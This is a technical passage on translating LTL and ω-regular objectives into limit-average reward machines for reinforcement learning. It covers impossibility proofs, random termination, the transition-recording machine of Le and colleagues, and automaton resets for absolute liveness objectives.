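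Next, consider a part of the machine that it can never leave and in which every state can reach every other. Feeding it labels without b eventually produces a negative loop, say of length k. From a state on this loop, the machine can read one b and then labels that lead back to the same state, a detour of k′ steps in total. An environment that forever alternates between m repetitions of the negative loop and one detour satisfies GF b. Its average exceeds that of the negative loop by at most k′/(mk + k′), which is below ε/2 for large m.

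The contradiction arises when the agent can choose between this environment and one that leads with probability p to a positive loop and otherwise to a dead end without b. For p close enough to 1, the second choice has the higher average reward, although it satisfies GF b only with probability p and the first satisfies it with certainty.

For example, a machine could give a reward of 1 if b held in the last ten steps, including the current one, and 0 otherwise. Positive loops average 1 and the only negative loop averages 0, the largest possible gap. If b holds once every 1,000 steps, the machine gives ten rewards per 1,000 steps, an average of 0.01. A gamble that leads to permanent b with probability 0.02 averages 0.02, so the learner prefers a 98% risk of failure to certain success. Extending the window to 1,000 steps fixes this environment but not one where b holds every 100,000 steps.

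### The mirror image for persistence

The same argument, with the roles of the labels exchanged, rules out deterministic abstract machines for FG b. Positive loops must again average more than negative ones. Once the machine is in a part it cannot leave, reading b repeatedly leads to a positive loop. A run can repeat this loop m times, read one label without b, return to the loop and start again. This run violates FG b, but its average approaches that of the positive loop as m grows. Now compare it with a gamble that reaches the same loop with probability p < 1 and otherwise reaches a dead end without b. The gamble's expected average is below the loop's by a fixed amount, so for large m the violating run has the higher average.

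The error is now worse, because the learner prefers certain failure to a gamble with any fixed success probability below 1. Suppose a strict machine gives 1 only if b held at the current step and the nine before it. A policy that interrupts b once every 1,000 steps loses ten rewards each time and still averages 0.99, while a gamble with a 98% chance of permanent b averages only 0.98.

This proof does not apply to the jumping automaton for FG b. The proof requires that suitable labels can force the machine into any state, and that the machine returns to the positive loop after each interruption. No label sequence can force the automaton to jump, and if it is interrupted after a jump, it cannot return to the positive loop.

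Deterministic Rabin automata do not help either if the reward depends only on the automaton's state and the current label. Hahn and colleagues use the objective FG a ∨ FG b, where exactly one of the two letters holds at each step and the automaton remembers the last one. Their impossibility theorem covers every way of aggregating rewards for which a random mixture of optimal positional policies is also optimal. The limit average does not have this property, although they say it does. With reward 1 for repeating a letter and 0 for changing it, "always a" and "always b" both average 1, while choosing the letter by a fair coin flip at each step averages 1/2.

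The conclusion still holds for the limit average when the policy can choose the letters freely. If alternating between the letters gives the best average, then alternating is optimal but violates the objective. Otherwise, repeating one letter is optimal. Inserting the other letter at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves the average unchanged, so the resulting policy is also optimal, but it violates the objective.

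### Limit-average automata without an environment

A committing choice solves the problem for persistence but not for recurrence, and the theory of weighted automata shows why. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) studies limit-average automata, which assign a number to each infinite label sequence. If the automaton is deterministic, this number is the long-run average of the weights along its run. If the automaton has choices, the number is the supremum of these averages over all its runs on the sequence.

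The jumping automaton gives exactly 1 to sequences that satisfy FG b and 0 to all others, but no limit-average automaton does this for GF b. A sequence on which b eventually stops must have value 0, so loops without b can average at most 0. Suppose an automaton has ten states and weights of at most 1, and b holds once every 1,000 steps. Between two b's, the automaton takes at most nine steps outside such loops, plus one step to read b. It therefore collects at most 10 per 1,000 steps, which gives the sequence a value of at most 0.01 when it should be 1. The same counting argument extends the theorem of Alur and colleagues to abstract machines in which the policy makes the choices.

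A simple example shows that choices add power. Let the value of a sequence be the larger of its long-run shares of *a* and *b*. An automaton with a choice can decide at the start which letter to count. A deterministic automaton would have to average 1 on every loop of *a*'s and every loop of *b*'s, so it would give a value near 1 to a sequence that alternates long, equal blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, when the correct value is 1/2. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger report in *Quantitative Languages* that most classes of weighted automata have no equivalent deterministic form.

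A weaker requirement is that a sequence satisfy the objective exactly when its value is at least some fixed threshold. Under this requirement, limit-average automata and ω-regular objectives are incomparable. Chatterjee and colleagues note that there are ω-regular sets that no limit-average automaton can define in this way. Conversely, a one-state automaton can define "b holds at least half the time in the long run", which is not ω-regular.

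The threshold is isolated if no sequence has a value close to it. A deterministic limit-average automaton with an isolated threshold defines an ω-regular set, and small changes to its weights do not alter that set. The machines for reachability and safety are robust in this way because all their averages are 0 or 1. Finer rewards do not make limit-average automata more expressive, because every such automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent one that uses only the weights 0 and 1.

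### Ranking all policies or finding the best one

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including LTL and limit-average reward functions, by the policy rankings each can produce in a given environment. They allow the designer to know the environment's probabilities. They find that LTL and limit-average reward can each express rankings that the other cannot.

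In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so a formula cannot strictly rank three such policies, but rewards can. The limit average cannot distinguish policies that behave identically after a finite time, which also causes the problem in the petrol station example.

Average reward and ω-regular objectives can both express some rankings of policies that discounted reward cannot. Suppose a robot waits in a hall and at each step enters the stairwell with probability δ. The probability of satisfying G ¬w (never entering the stairwell) is 1 for δ = 0 and 0 for every δ > 0. The average reward takes the same values if the robot receives 1 at each step outside the stairwell and 0 inside it. A discounted return changes continuously with δ, so it cannot rank δ = 0 strictly first and all other values equal.

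These results do not settle whether a translation preserves optimal policies. A translation only has to put the right policies at the top of the ranking, so it does not matter that LTL cannot order three policies. Subramani and colleagues also consider only positional policies, including randomised ones. At the petrol station, such a policy either never turns off or, with probability 1, turns off infinitely often. All positional policies therefore have satisfaction probability 0, and a constant reward reproduces their ranking. The impossibility appears only once the car can remember whether it has already visited. The 17 formalisms include reward machines with discounting but not with limit-average reward.

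### What the proofs leave open

The theorem on GF b depends on the machine being finite. A machine with infinitely many states could give reward 1 at step t if b held at least once in the last √t steps, and 0 otherwise. If b eventually stops occurring, the average reward is 0. If a finite-memory policy reaches a recurrent class containing b, the probability that b was absent from the last √t steps shrinks so fast that, with probability 1, this happens at only finitely many steps, so the average is 1.

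For finite-memory policies, the average reward therefore equals the satisfaction probability, and for other policies it is never higher. This reward can be computed from the labels alone and is correct for GF b in every finite MDP. However, it needs a clock that counts forever, which makes the product infinite, so the guarantees of algorithms for finite MDPs no longer apply.

Another approach is to change the environment. Alur and colleagues define reductions that build a new MDP around the original simulator. Each new state contains an old one, and each step either calls the simulator once or changes only the added part of the state. The probability of a call must not depend on the transition probabilities P, so a learner can run the new MDP without knowing P. The definition includes the ordinary product with a reward machine, as well as constructions that add an action for committing to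 a guess. Proofs that assume a fixed MDP do not apply to these reductions.

Finally, the theorem on GF b is about using one machine for all environments, and the environment in which that machine fails can be much larger than the machine. Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows the states, actions and labels could build a separate machine for each environment. Such a machine may also read states and actions, as the one for the door does. Le and colleagues prove that finite machines of this kind are enough for every ω-regular objective.

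## Translations that cover every ω-regular objective

Two constructions turn every ω-regular objective into a limit-average problem. Random termination adds only one state to the product MDP, but the designer must choose a parameter whose safe values depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The reward machine in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* needs no such parameter, but it stores every transition it has read, and its size grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

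### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues published random termination in 2018. They start from the product of the environment and a suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and add a sink t, a state that no action can leave. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues normally, where ζ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 at every step in t and 0 everywhere else. A learner can simulate this without knowing P by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition.

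A run that reaches t has an average reward of 1, and any other run has an average of 0, so a policy's limit-average reward is its probability of reaching t. Let N be the number of accepting transitions that the run would take if the coin never ended it. The run avoids t with probability ζᴺ, which is 0 if N is infinite. It follows that

avg(π) = E[1 − ζᴺ] = sat(π) + surplus(π),

where sat(π) is the probability that N is infinite, and the surplus is what runs with a finite N contribute. The objective requires infinitely many accepting transitions, but the reward now depends on a single event, the arrival in t. Random termination thus reduces recurrence to reachability, which a limit average can express exactly.

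The frequency of accepting transitions no longer affects the average of a run that satisfies the objective. In the earlier example, the ladder leads to a dock with probability 0.6, and the corridor always leads to a ring with one charger in ten cells. On the ring, the robot takes ten times as many steps to reach t as at the dock, but it reaches t with probability 1. The corridor therefore has an average of 1 and the ladder 0.6, whatever the value of ζ.

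The surplus is the remaining source of error. Since 1 − ζⁿ is at most n(1 − ζ), the surplus of a positional policy is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a recurrent class. f is finite in a finite product, so the surplus goes to 0 as ζ approaches 1.

### How close to 1 ζ has to be

Suppose the robot again has the objective GF c and must choose once between the ladder and a battery pack that provides exactly ten charges. The pack can never satisfy GF c, but each charge gives the run a chance to reach t. With ζ = 0.9, the pack's average is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, so the learner prefers it to the ladder. With ζ = 0.99, the pack's average falls to about 0.10 and the learner chooses the ladder. The preference changes at ζ ≈ 0.912.

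Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has such a threshold. The product has finitely many positional policies, so f has a largest value among them, f_max. For the same reason, the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of any suboptimal positional policy has a smallest value, δ. If (1 − ζ)f_max < δ, no surplus can close the gap, so the positional policy with the best average also has the best satisfaction probability. In the battery example, f_max is 10 and δ is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.94 meets this condition.

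Both f_max and δ depend on P. To see how much this matters, replace the battery pack with an old charger that breaks for good with probability q after each charge. The robot will eventually be left without a charger, so the satisfaction probability is 0 for every q > 0. Its average under random termination is

(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζq).

For ζ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, this is 0.91, well above the ladder's 0.6. At ζ = 0.99, the learner makes the wrong choice whenever the charger lasts for more than about 150 charges on average. Raising ζ to 0.9999 raises this limit to about 15,000 charges, but for every ζ the learner still chooses wrongly if q is small enough. The designer needs a lower bound on q to choose a safe ζ. A complete map of the building would not help, because the possible transitions are the same for all values of q between 0 and 1.

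Alur and colleagues therefore treat random termination as a family of reductions, one for each ζ, rather than a single reduction that preserves optimality. They note that in practice people set the parameter to a large default value. Chang and Bansal make the same objection to this whole line of work, that no fixed choice of the parameter can be certified in advance.

However, every ζ is correct if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. Such a policy has an average of 1, and any policy that fails with positive probability has a lower average, since 1 − ζᴺ is below 1 for every finite N. For example, if the robot can choose the corridor instead of the ladder, the corridor's average of 1 exceeds the old charger's 0.91. But the margin is only 0.09, and it shrinks as q decreases.

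An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows that learning can fail in practice when the margin is small. In their test environment, the learner chooses once between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component without any, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, five times for each ζ. In theory the second chain is better for every ζ. But for small ζ the estimated values were indistinguishable, so the software mixed the two actions equally and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. This probability jumped to 1 only for larger ζ. The estimated value of the wrong chain fell to its true satisfaction probability, 0, at ζ = 0.9999.

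The software chooses at random among the actions with the highest value because always choosing the same one can fail. Suppose a state has two loops, one accepting and one not. Both actions have the value 1, because the robot can take the non-accepting loop now and the accepting one later, but a policy that always takes the non-accepting loop has an average of 0. If the robot chooses at random, it takes the accepting loop infinitely often with probability 1.

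A larger ζ is safer, but it also makes rewards rarer. At ζ = 0.9999, a run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t, which on the ten-cell ring means 100,000 steps without any reward. Alur and colleagues describe a later variant with more frequent rewards, which discounts only at steps that give a reward. If each accepting transition gives 1 − ζ and multiplies all later rewards by ζ, a run with N accepting transitions collects

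(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᴺ.

This equals its probability of reaching t under random termination, so every policy has the same value in both schemes, and the same values of ζ are safe.

### One action per state

Le and colleagues avoid the parameter by rewarding the robot for staying in the right part of the product instead of counting accepting transitions. Rewarding every state of an accepting end component would also reward a robot that never leaves the office, so they define an accepting simple end component as an accepting end component with exactly one action per state.

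The robot has no choices left when it follows these fixed actions, and the component is strongly connected, so the run visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. These states include one from some set Aᵢ of the Rabin automaton and none from the matching Rᵢ, so the automaton accepts the run. A robot that stays in such a component and follows its actions therefore satisfies the objective. This does not hold for accepting end components in general.

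It is enough to consider simple components, because every accepting end component contains one. Suppose a state s in an accepting end component has two or more actions. Some path leads from s to an accepting state without returning to s. We keep the first action of this path, delete one of the other actions at s, and then delete all states that the robot can no longer reach from s. The remaining set is still closed and still contains the accepting state. It is also still strongly connected, because each remaining state had a path to s that did not use the deleted action. Repeating this step eventually leaves one action per state.

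On the upper floor of its building, the robot can take the action "work" or "drive" in the office, and only "drive" starts a path to the charger. Deleting "work" leaves the simple component in which the robot shuttles between the office and the charger.

### A machine for known transitions

Suppose for now that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer can then list accepting simple end components C₁, …, Cₙ of the product that together contain every state in any such component. If a state is in several of them, the first one on the list determines its fixed action.

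The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and has one extra state, ⊥. It gives a reward of 1 at every step that starts in a listed state and 0 at every other step. If the robot ever takes an action other than the fixed one in a listed state, the machine moves to ⊥ and gives 0 forever. When components overlap, following the fixed actions can take the run from one component to another, but only to one earlier on the list, so the run changes components finitely often and eventually stays in one.

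For GF c in the robot's building, the robot earns nothing on the ramp, then 1 at every step as long as it shuttles between office and charger. Taking the ramp and then shuttling gives an average of 1, while taking the stairs and then shuttling gives 1/2. Each average equals the probability of satisfying the objective. If the old charger can break, the robot cannot be sure of staying there, so the old charger is not part of any listed component and the robot earns nothing there, however small q is.

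The reward is stricter than the objective, however. A robot that works for nine steps between trips to the charger satisfies GF c with probability 1, but its first step of work ends all reward, so its average is 0. The translation guarantees that a policy with the best average is also best for the objective, but policies that satisfy the objective can have different averages. A user who also wants the robot to work has to specify this separately.

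Le and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that this machine is correct for all probabilities compatible with the given set of possible transitions. It has only one more state than the automaton. They note that finding a suitable list of components may take more than polynomial time, and they offer a polynomial-time alternative. Standard graph algorithms find accepting end components that cover all relevant states, and the deletion procedure then extracts one simple component from each. A policy that enters one of the larger components first moves to the simple one inside it and begins to collect rewards there.

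### A machine that records transitions

The designer usually does not know which transitions are possible, so the general machine of Le and colleagues records them during the run. Its state is (q, f, E), where q is the automaton's state, f is a flag with the values ⊤ and ⊥, and E is the set of product transitions that have occurred so far. The machine starts with q as the automaton's initial state, f = ⊤ and E empty.

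For each possible E, the designer computes a list of accepting simple end components as if E contained all possible transitions. After each step, the machine updates q as the automaton would and changes f and E by the following rules:

- If the transition is not in E, the machine adds it to E and sets f to ⊤.
- If the transition is in E, f is ⊤, and the robot took an action other than the fixed one in a listed state, the machine sets f to ⊥.
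- In all other cases, f and E stay the same.

The reward for a step is 1 if f is ⊤ and the step starts in a product state listed for the current E, and 0 otherwise.

The flag has to be reversible because the components listed for E may not exist. An action that has always returned the robot to the same room may later take it to the stairwell. The robot must not lose all future reward for not staying in a component that was never closed. New transitions can reset the flag only finitely many times, because there are finitely many to discover.

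Le and colleagues run the machine on their example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton is in q₀ before any visit, in q₁ after one visit and in q₂ after more than one, and it accepts if the run stays in q₁ forever. Suppose the car drives on once, turns off to the station, returns to the road and then drives on forever. The first three steps earn nothing because E contains no accepting component. The fourth step is the first time the car drives on with the automaton in q₁. It also earns nothing, but it adds a loop to E that forms an accepting simple end component, so every later step earns 1. The average is 0.996 after 1,000 steps and tends to 1.

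If the car turns off again, the automaton moves to q₂ and can never leave it. There is no accepting component in q₂, so all later rewards are 0. A car that never visits the station also receives 0 forever. Visiting exactly once therefore gives a higher average reward than never visiting. No reward function that depends only on the current transition can achieve this.

The machine also works for the door example, where every fixed reward function fails. Once the robot has gone through the door and returned, E contains a component in which "try the door" is the fixed action, and every later step earns 1. Trying the door forever therefore has an average reward of 1 if the door can open and 0 if it cannot. Climbing to the dock has an average reward equal to its success probability, so the ranking is correct in both cases.

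With the old charger, the machine misclassifies the loop at the charger as an accepting component after the first charge, and the robot earns 1 per step until the charger breaks. For q = 0.001, this takes about 1,000 steps on average. The breakdown is a new transition, which shows that the component is not closed, and the rewards stop. The total reward is finite, so the limit average is 0, whereas random termination with ζ = 0.99 gave 0.91.

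### Why the best average gives the best chance

The correctness of the general machine (Theorem 12) follows from two statements, which Le and colleagues prove as Lemma 14. For every MDP:

1. every policy π satisfies avg(π) ≤ sat(π);
2. for every policy π, there is a policy π′ with sat(π) ≤ avg(π′).

Together, these statements imply that the best average and the best satisfaction probability are the same number v. A policy with average v has a satisfaction probability of at least v by the first statement, and no policy can exceed v.

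To prove the first statement, consider a run after the last new transition has entered E. From then on, once the flag is ⊥, it stays ⊥. If the run enters a listed state with the flag at ⊤, it either follows the fixed actions forever or loses all later reward. Each run therefore has an average reward of 1 or 0, and a run with average 1 eventually stays in one component listed for the final E. It remains to show that the automaton accepts such a run.

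The published proof uses the fact that, with probability 1, E eventually contains every transition that the component's actions can produce, so the component is real. This holds if the run takes each of those actions infinitely often, because each then produces all its possible outcomes with probability 1, as in the earlier proof about end components. The run does meet this condition. At least one state recurs infinitely often, and every transition in E has positive probability because it has already occurred, so recurrence spreads along these transitions to the whole component.

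This last observation is enough to prove the first statement. The run visits every state of the component infinitely often, including an accepting one, and never leaves the component for a state in Rᵢ. The automaton therefore accepts the run, even if the component has exits that the run never takes.

Seeing all transitions matters more for the second statement. Given π, let π′ follow π until the run reaches a state in an accepting simple end component of the real product. From then on, π′ takes the fixed actions that a designer who knew every possible transition would have listed. A run that satisfies the objective reaches such a state with probability 1, so π′ reaches one with at least the probability that π satisfies the objective. But π′ earns rewards only if these actions match the machine's list, which is based on E rather than the real transitions.

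The two lists eventually agree because of how E fills up. π′ takes no action in any state of a real component until it reaches such a component, and afterwards it takes only one action in each of these states, so E never contains an alternative that could form a false component there. Once the run has taken every transition of the component in which it settles, E allows only that component for these states. The last of these transitions to occur also sets the flag to ⊤, and every later step earns a reward of 1. The definition of π′ uses information that the learner lacks, which is acceptable because the proof only requires that such a policy exist.

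The argument does not bound how long this takes. An outcome with probability one in a million will probably not appear in the first thousand attempts, and until it does, the machine may reward a component that does not exist. Rewards from a finite period do not affect the limit average, but they can affect the estimates of a learner trained only on finite runs.

Lemma 14 also covers nearly optimal policies, which matters because learning algorithms usually find approximate solutions. If avg(π) ≥ v − ε, then sat(π) ≥ avg(π) ≥ v − ε, so a policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

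Random termination has no such guarantee, even if ζ is above the threshold. With ζ = 0.92 in the battery example, the policy with the best average correctly chooses the ladder. But the battery pack's average is 0.57, only slightly below the ladder's 0.6, even though its satisfaction probability is 0. A policy within ε of the best average can fall short of the best satisfaction probability by as much as ε plus its own surplus.

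### The answers to two open problems

Alur and colleagues asked, as their Open Problem 1, whether an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to limit-average reward machines exists. Theorem 12 shows that one does, for all ω-regular objectives. This is compatible with their theorem that no abstract machine works for GF b in every environment, because the general machine reads states and actions as well as labels, and the designer builds a different one for each set of states and actions.

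The two papers define reward machines slightly differently. For Alur and colleagues, the machine's next state depends only on its current state and the environment's next state. Le and colleagues let it depend on the action too. Their construction uses the action because two actions can lead to the same next state, and the machine must track whether the robot took the fixed one. Theorem 12 therefore resolves the question for a broader class of machines, but does not by itself settle the narrower version. The difference disappears if the environment's state also records the last action.

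Open Problem 2, which allows such changes to the environment, is to find a reduction from LTL to limit-average or discounted rewards that is correct for every P and that a learner can simulate one step at a time. Alur and colleagues show that the product of an environment with a reward machine is a reduction of this type, and their definition allows updates that depend on the action. The product with the general machine therefore also solves Open Problem 2, although Le and colleagues list only Open Problem 1 and a later problem about learning as solved.

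This answer uses limit-average rewards. For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues prove that no step-by-step reduction can also guarantee that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal, even for safety objectives.

### The price of the general machine

The petrol station example has two environment states, three automaton states and two actions. The product has six states, so there are 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 possible transitions, and E can be any subset of them. With three values of q and two of f, the machine has 6 × 2⁷² states, or about 3 × 10²².

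Most of these states can never occur. The automaton is deterministic, so a product state, an action and the next environment state determine the next product state. This leaves 24 conceivable transitions and about 100 million machine states. In the actual environment, where the car can only return to the road from the station, transitions can enter E in only a few orders, so the machine can reach just 28 states. A learner has to consider 36 combinations of these with the car's position. Random termination needs six states for the same problem, namely the five reachable product states and the sink.

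The growth is exponential even if we count only reachable states. Suppose a hall has 30 side rooms that the robot can visit in any order. The environment has 31 states, but E records which rooms the robot has visited, so the machine can reach more than a billion states.

Running the machine still takes little computation. E fits into 72 bits, one for each conceivable transition, and a program can compute the list of components for the current E when needed. Learning is harder, because an algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for each state must treat the same position in the hall as a new situation for every different E. The machine also starts each episode with an empty E, so it has to collect the transitions again every time. Although the reward depends on E, an optimal policy does not need to, since a positional policy on the original product already achieves the best satisfaction probability.

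Storing environment transitions instead of product transitions would shrink the machine. The petrol example has only eight environment transitions, and the known automaton supplies the rest. But the proof of Lemma 14 would no longer work as it stands, because it relies on π′ having tried no other actions in the states of a real component. If E ignores the automaton's state, the robot may already have tried other actions in the same room at an earlier stage of its task. Incomplete experience with these actions could create a false component and make the machine withhold rewards from the correct policy.

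Le and colleagues acknowledge that the general machine is exponentially large. They observe that the machine for known transitions is as large as the automaton, apart from the extra state, and conjecture that this size is minimal. They give no lower bound for the general case, so a much smaller machine may exist.

The conjecture can only hold for the worst case, because some objectives need less memory than their automata have. For GF c with known transitions, it is enough to use a plain reward function that gives 1 for the fixed action in a listed state and 0 otherwise. A policy with the best average must then reach the listed states with the highest possible probability and depart from the fixed actions with a frequency that tends to 0. Avoiding the charger forever would require departures with a positive frequency, so the robot still visits it infinitely often with probability 1. The earlier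 impossibility proof for GF c does not apply, because it compares a door that never opens with one that sometimes does, which have different possible transitions.

The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence of how the general machine performs with a learner. Later work has mostly tried to avoid that machine. Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards without a record of past transitions, but only for absolute liveness objectives. In October 2026, Chang and Bansal still named the algorithm of Le and colleagues as the only earlier one guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy for all of LTL. Their review of related work mentions neither a smaller machine nor a correction to the proof.

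Chang and Bansal learn reachability probabilities directly, without a parameter like ζ or a stored set of transitions. Their method requires an environment with no end components outside its terminal states. Merging each maximal end component into a single state puts any MDP in this form, but finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, which is the information the general machine collects in E.

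## Resetting the automaton to learn in one unbroken run

Random termination and the reward machine of *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* can both lead a learner into a part of the product that it can never leave. It then has nothing more to learn until the environment is reset to its initial state, which never happens in the continuing setting. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by restricting both the environment and the objective, and their 2026 article extends the method. The environment must be communicating, which means the learner can reach any state from any other. The objective must be one that a successful run still satisfies when any finite beginning is added to it. Only the automaton can then get stuck, and the learner can restart it at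 any time because it is part of the learner's software.

### Four classes of objectives

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized the idea that something good eventually happens. An objective is a liveness objective if every finite label sequence has a continuation that satisfies it. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, introduced absolute liveness and formally defined stable and fairness objectives. These definitions depend on whether a satisfying sequence still satisfies the objective after we add or remove labels at its start. In the table, w means the robot is in the stairwell, c that it is at the charger, r that a request arrives and d that the robot makes a delivery.

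| Class | Condition | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Every finite sequence has a satisfying continuation | G(r → F d) | G ¬w |
| Absolute liveness | Satisfiable, and adding any finite prefix preserves satisfaction | F c | G(r → F d) |
| Stable | Removing any finite prefix preserves satisfaction | G ¬w | F c |
| Fairness | Both absolute liveness and stable | GF c | F c |

The formula G(r → F d), "every request eventually leads to a delivery", is a liveness property because any finite sequence can be extended to satisfy it by adding a delivery. But it is not an absolute liveness property, because a sequence with no requests and no deliveries satisfies it and adding a single request at the front violates it. F c is not stable because removing the start of a sequence may remove the only visit to the charger.

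In LTL, a satisfiable formula φ expresses an absolute liveness objective exactly when it is equivalent to Fφ. Both GF c and FG o pass this test. The class is also closed under "or", and under "and" as long as the result is satisfiable. It therefore contains every formula of the form

(FG a₁ ∧ GF b₁) ∨ … ∨ (FG aₙ ∧ GF bₙ),

and Kazemi and colleagues point out that the automata for such formulas need more and more priorities as n grows. The restriction thus limits what an objective can demand of the beginning of a run, but not how complicated its long-run demands can be.

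Fairness objectives, like limit averages, ignore finite prefixes. Absolute liveness guarantees only that adding a finite prefix to a satisfying run leaves it satisfying, but this is the property that matters for learning in a single run. Whatever the robot did while exploring, it can still satisfy the objective by behaving well from then on. With G ¬w, one fall during exploration would violate the objective for the rest of the run.

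### What "eventually φ" gives up

Alpern and Schneider prove that every objective is the intersection of a safety objective and a liveness objective. Excluding safety therefore affects many objectives that are not purely about safety. For an objective φ outside the class, Kazemi and colleagues suggest using Fφ instead, which is always an absolute liveness objective if φ is satisfiable. How much this changes depends on φ:

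- G ¬w becomes FG ¬w, which allows any finite number of falls.
- "Visit the petrol station exactly once" becomes "visit it at least once, but only finitely often".
- G(r → F d) becomes equivalent to GF r → GF d, so the robot must make infinitely many deliveries if it receives infinitely many requests. It may still leave the last request before a quiet period unanswered.
- ¬c U m, "do not charge before collecting the mail", becomes F m. The order disappears completely.

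Some ordered tasks are already in the class and need no weakening. For example, F(m ∧ F c), "collect the mail and later charge", qualifies because an earlier visit to the charger does no harm. The method loses only the ability to forbid things at the start, but that is the purpose of many safety requirements. The machine of Le and colleagues handles all four original objectives, but its products are generally multichain.

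### A communicating environment with a product that gets stuck

Suppose an environment has two states, one labelled a and one not, and the robot can stay where it is or move to the other state at each step. The objective, (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), is to eventually stay in one state forever. Its automaton has a waiting state and two committed states. In one committed state, every label with a is accepting, and in the other, every label without a is accepting. Any other label read in a committed state leads to a dead state.

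Although the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton is not, because once the automaton has committed to a, no sequence of moves can bring it to the state committed to ¬a. If a learner commits to a and then tries the other room, the automaton enters a dead state and every later reward is 0, so the learner cannot make a second attempt.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes that products with automata are generally not communicating, and uses a reset mechanism to handle this.

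### A reset with a penalty

Kazemi and colleagues add one action ε to every product state. It takes the automaton back to its initial state q₀ and leaves the environment where it is. The rewards are

- c for a reset, where c is a negative number;
- 1 for an accepting transition;
- 0 for every other transition.

By their Lemma 4.3, the product is now communicating. To get from any product state to any other, the robot first walks to the environment's initial state s₀, which it can do because the environment is communicating. It then resets the automaton, which puts it in (s₀, q₀). The product contains only states reachable from (s₀, q₀), so the robot can get to any of them from there.

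Resets do not make the objective easier to satisfy. If a run has finitely many resets and the automaton accepts what follows the last one, the run's labels form a finite prefix followed by a sequence that satisfies the objective. An absolute liveness objective therefore holds for the whole run. A run with infinitely many resets is rejected, even if it takes infinitely many accepting transitions. Kazemi and colleagues encode this by giving priority 1 to ordinary transitions, 2 to accepting ones and 3 to resets. The automaton accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is 2, and it remains good-for-MDPs.

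The same construction would change an objective outside the class. With G ¬w, the robot could fall, climb out, reset the automaton and from then on collect a reward of 1 per step. In general, an automaton for φ that may restart finitely many times accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy Fφ.

### Why a large enough penalty works

By Lemma 4.4, there is a threshold c* < 0 such that, for every c < c*, every positional policy with the best average on the product also has the best satisfaction probability.

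The proof first shows that resetting forever is not optimal when c is sufficiently negative. Consider a recurrent class in which a positional policy resets with long-run frequency p > 0 and takes accepting transitions with frequency h. The policy's average reward in this class is h + pc. Since h is at most 1 − p, this average is negative whenever c < −1/p. There are finitely many positional policies, so p has a smallest positive value p_min, and the proof sets c* = −1/p_min. A policy that never resets has an average reward of at least 0, so when c < c*, no optimal policy ends up in a class with resets.

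Next, suppose the best average v is positive. Every recurrent class that an optimal policy can reach must have average v. If one had a lower average, the robot could move from it to a better class with probability 1, because the product is communicating. Since v > 0, each of these classes contains an accepting transition. The run therefore resets only finitely often and then takes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it satisfies the objective with probability 1.

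Kazemi and colleagues argue that if the best average is 0, no policy can reach an accepting transition, so all policies are equally good. The first claim is too strong. Suppose the robot walks around a ring of three cells labelled a, a and ¬a, with the objective FG a. It can commit at the first a and take an accepting transition at the second, but the commitment then fails at the third cell. Each lap takes three moves and a reset, so the average is (1 + c)/4. For c < −1 this is negative, so the best average is 0, although the robot can reach an accepting transition on every lap.

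The conclusion still holds under the weaker premise that no policy can take accepting transitions forever with only finitely many resets. If some policy satisfied the objective with positive probability, the product would contain a reachable accepting end component without resets, because the automaton is good-for-MDPs. A positional policy could reach this component and keep taking its accepting transitions, which would give a positive average. So if the best average is 0, every policy satisfies the objective with probability 0, and all policies are optimal.

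Kazemi and colleagues conclude that differential Q-learning, a standard algorithm for average rewards, converges to a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the objective if c is suitable. The learner can build the product as it goes and does not need to know the environment's graph.

### Satisfaction with probability 0 or 1

The proof implies that, in a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for an absolute liveness objective is either 0 or 1. Kazemi and colleagues state this separately as Lemma 5.2, which they need for a two-layer machine that also maximises a second reward. The lemma must refer to the best policy, because a robot that tosses a coin once and then stays either in a or out of it forever satisfies FG a with probability 1/2.

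This is because the robot can try again. If some policy satisfies the objective with positive probability, the robot can get from (s₀, q₀) to an accepting end component within some number of steps with probability at least g > 0. After a failed attempt, it walks back to s₀, restarts the automaton and makes another attempt. The chance of n failures in a row is at most (1 − g)ⁿ, which tends to 0, and the failed attempts only add a finite prefix.

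The conflict between the ladder and the corridor therefore cannot arise in a communicating environment.

Safety objectives do not have this property. Suppose the robot's first step takes it through the stairwell with probability 1/2, and it can always climb out again. The environment can be communicating, but the best probability of satisfying G ¬w is still 1/2, and a second attempt cannot improve it.

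### The right penalty depends on unknown probabilities

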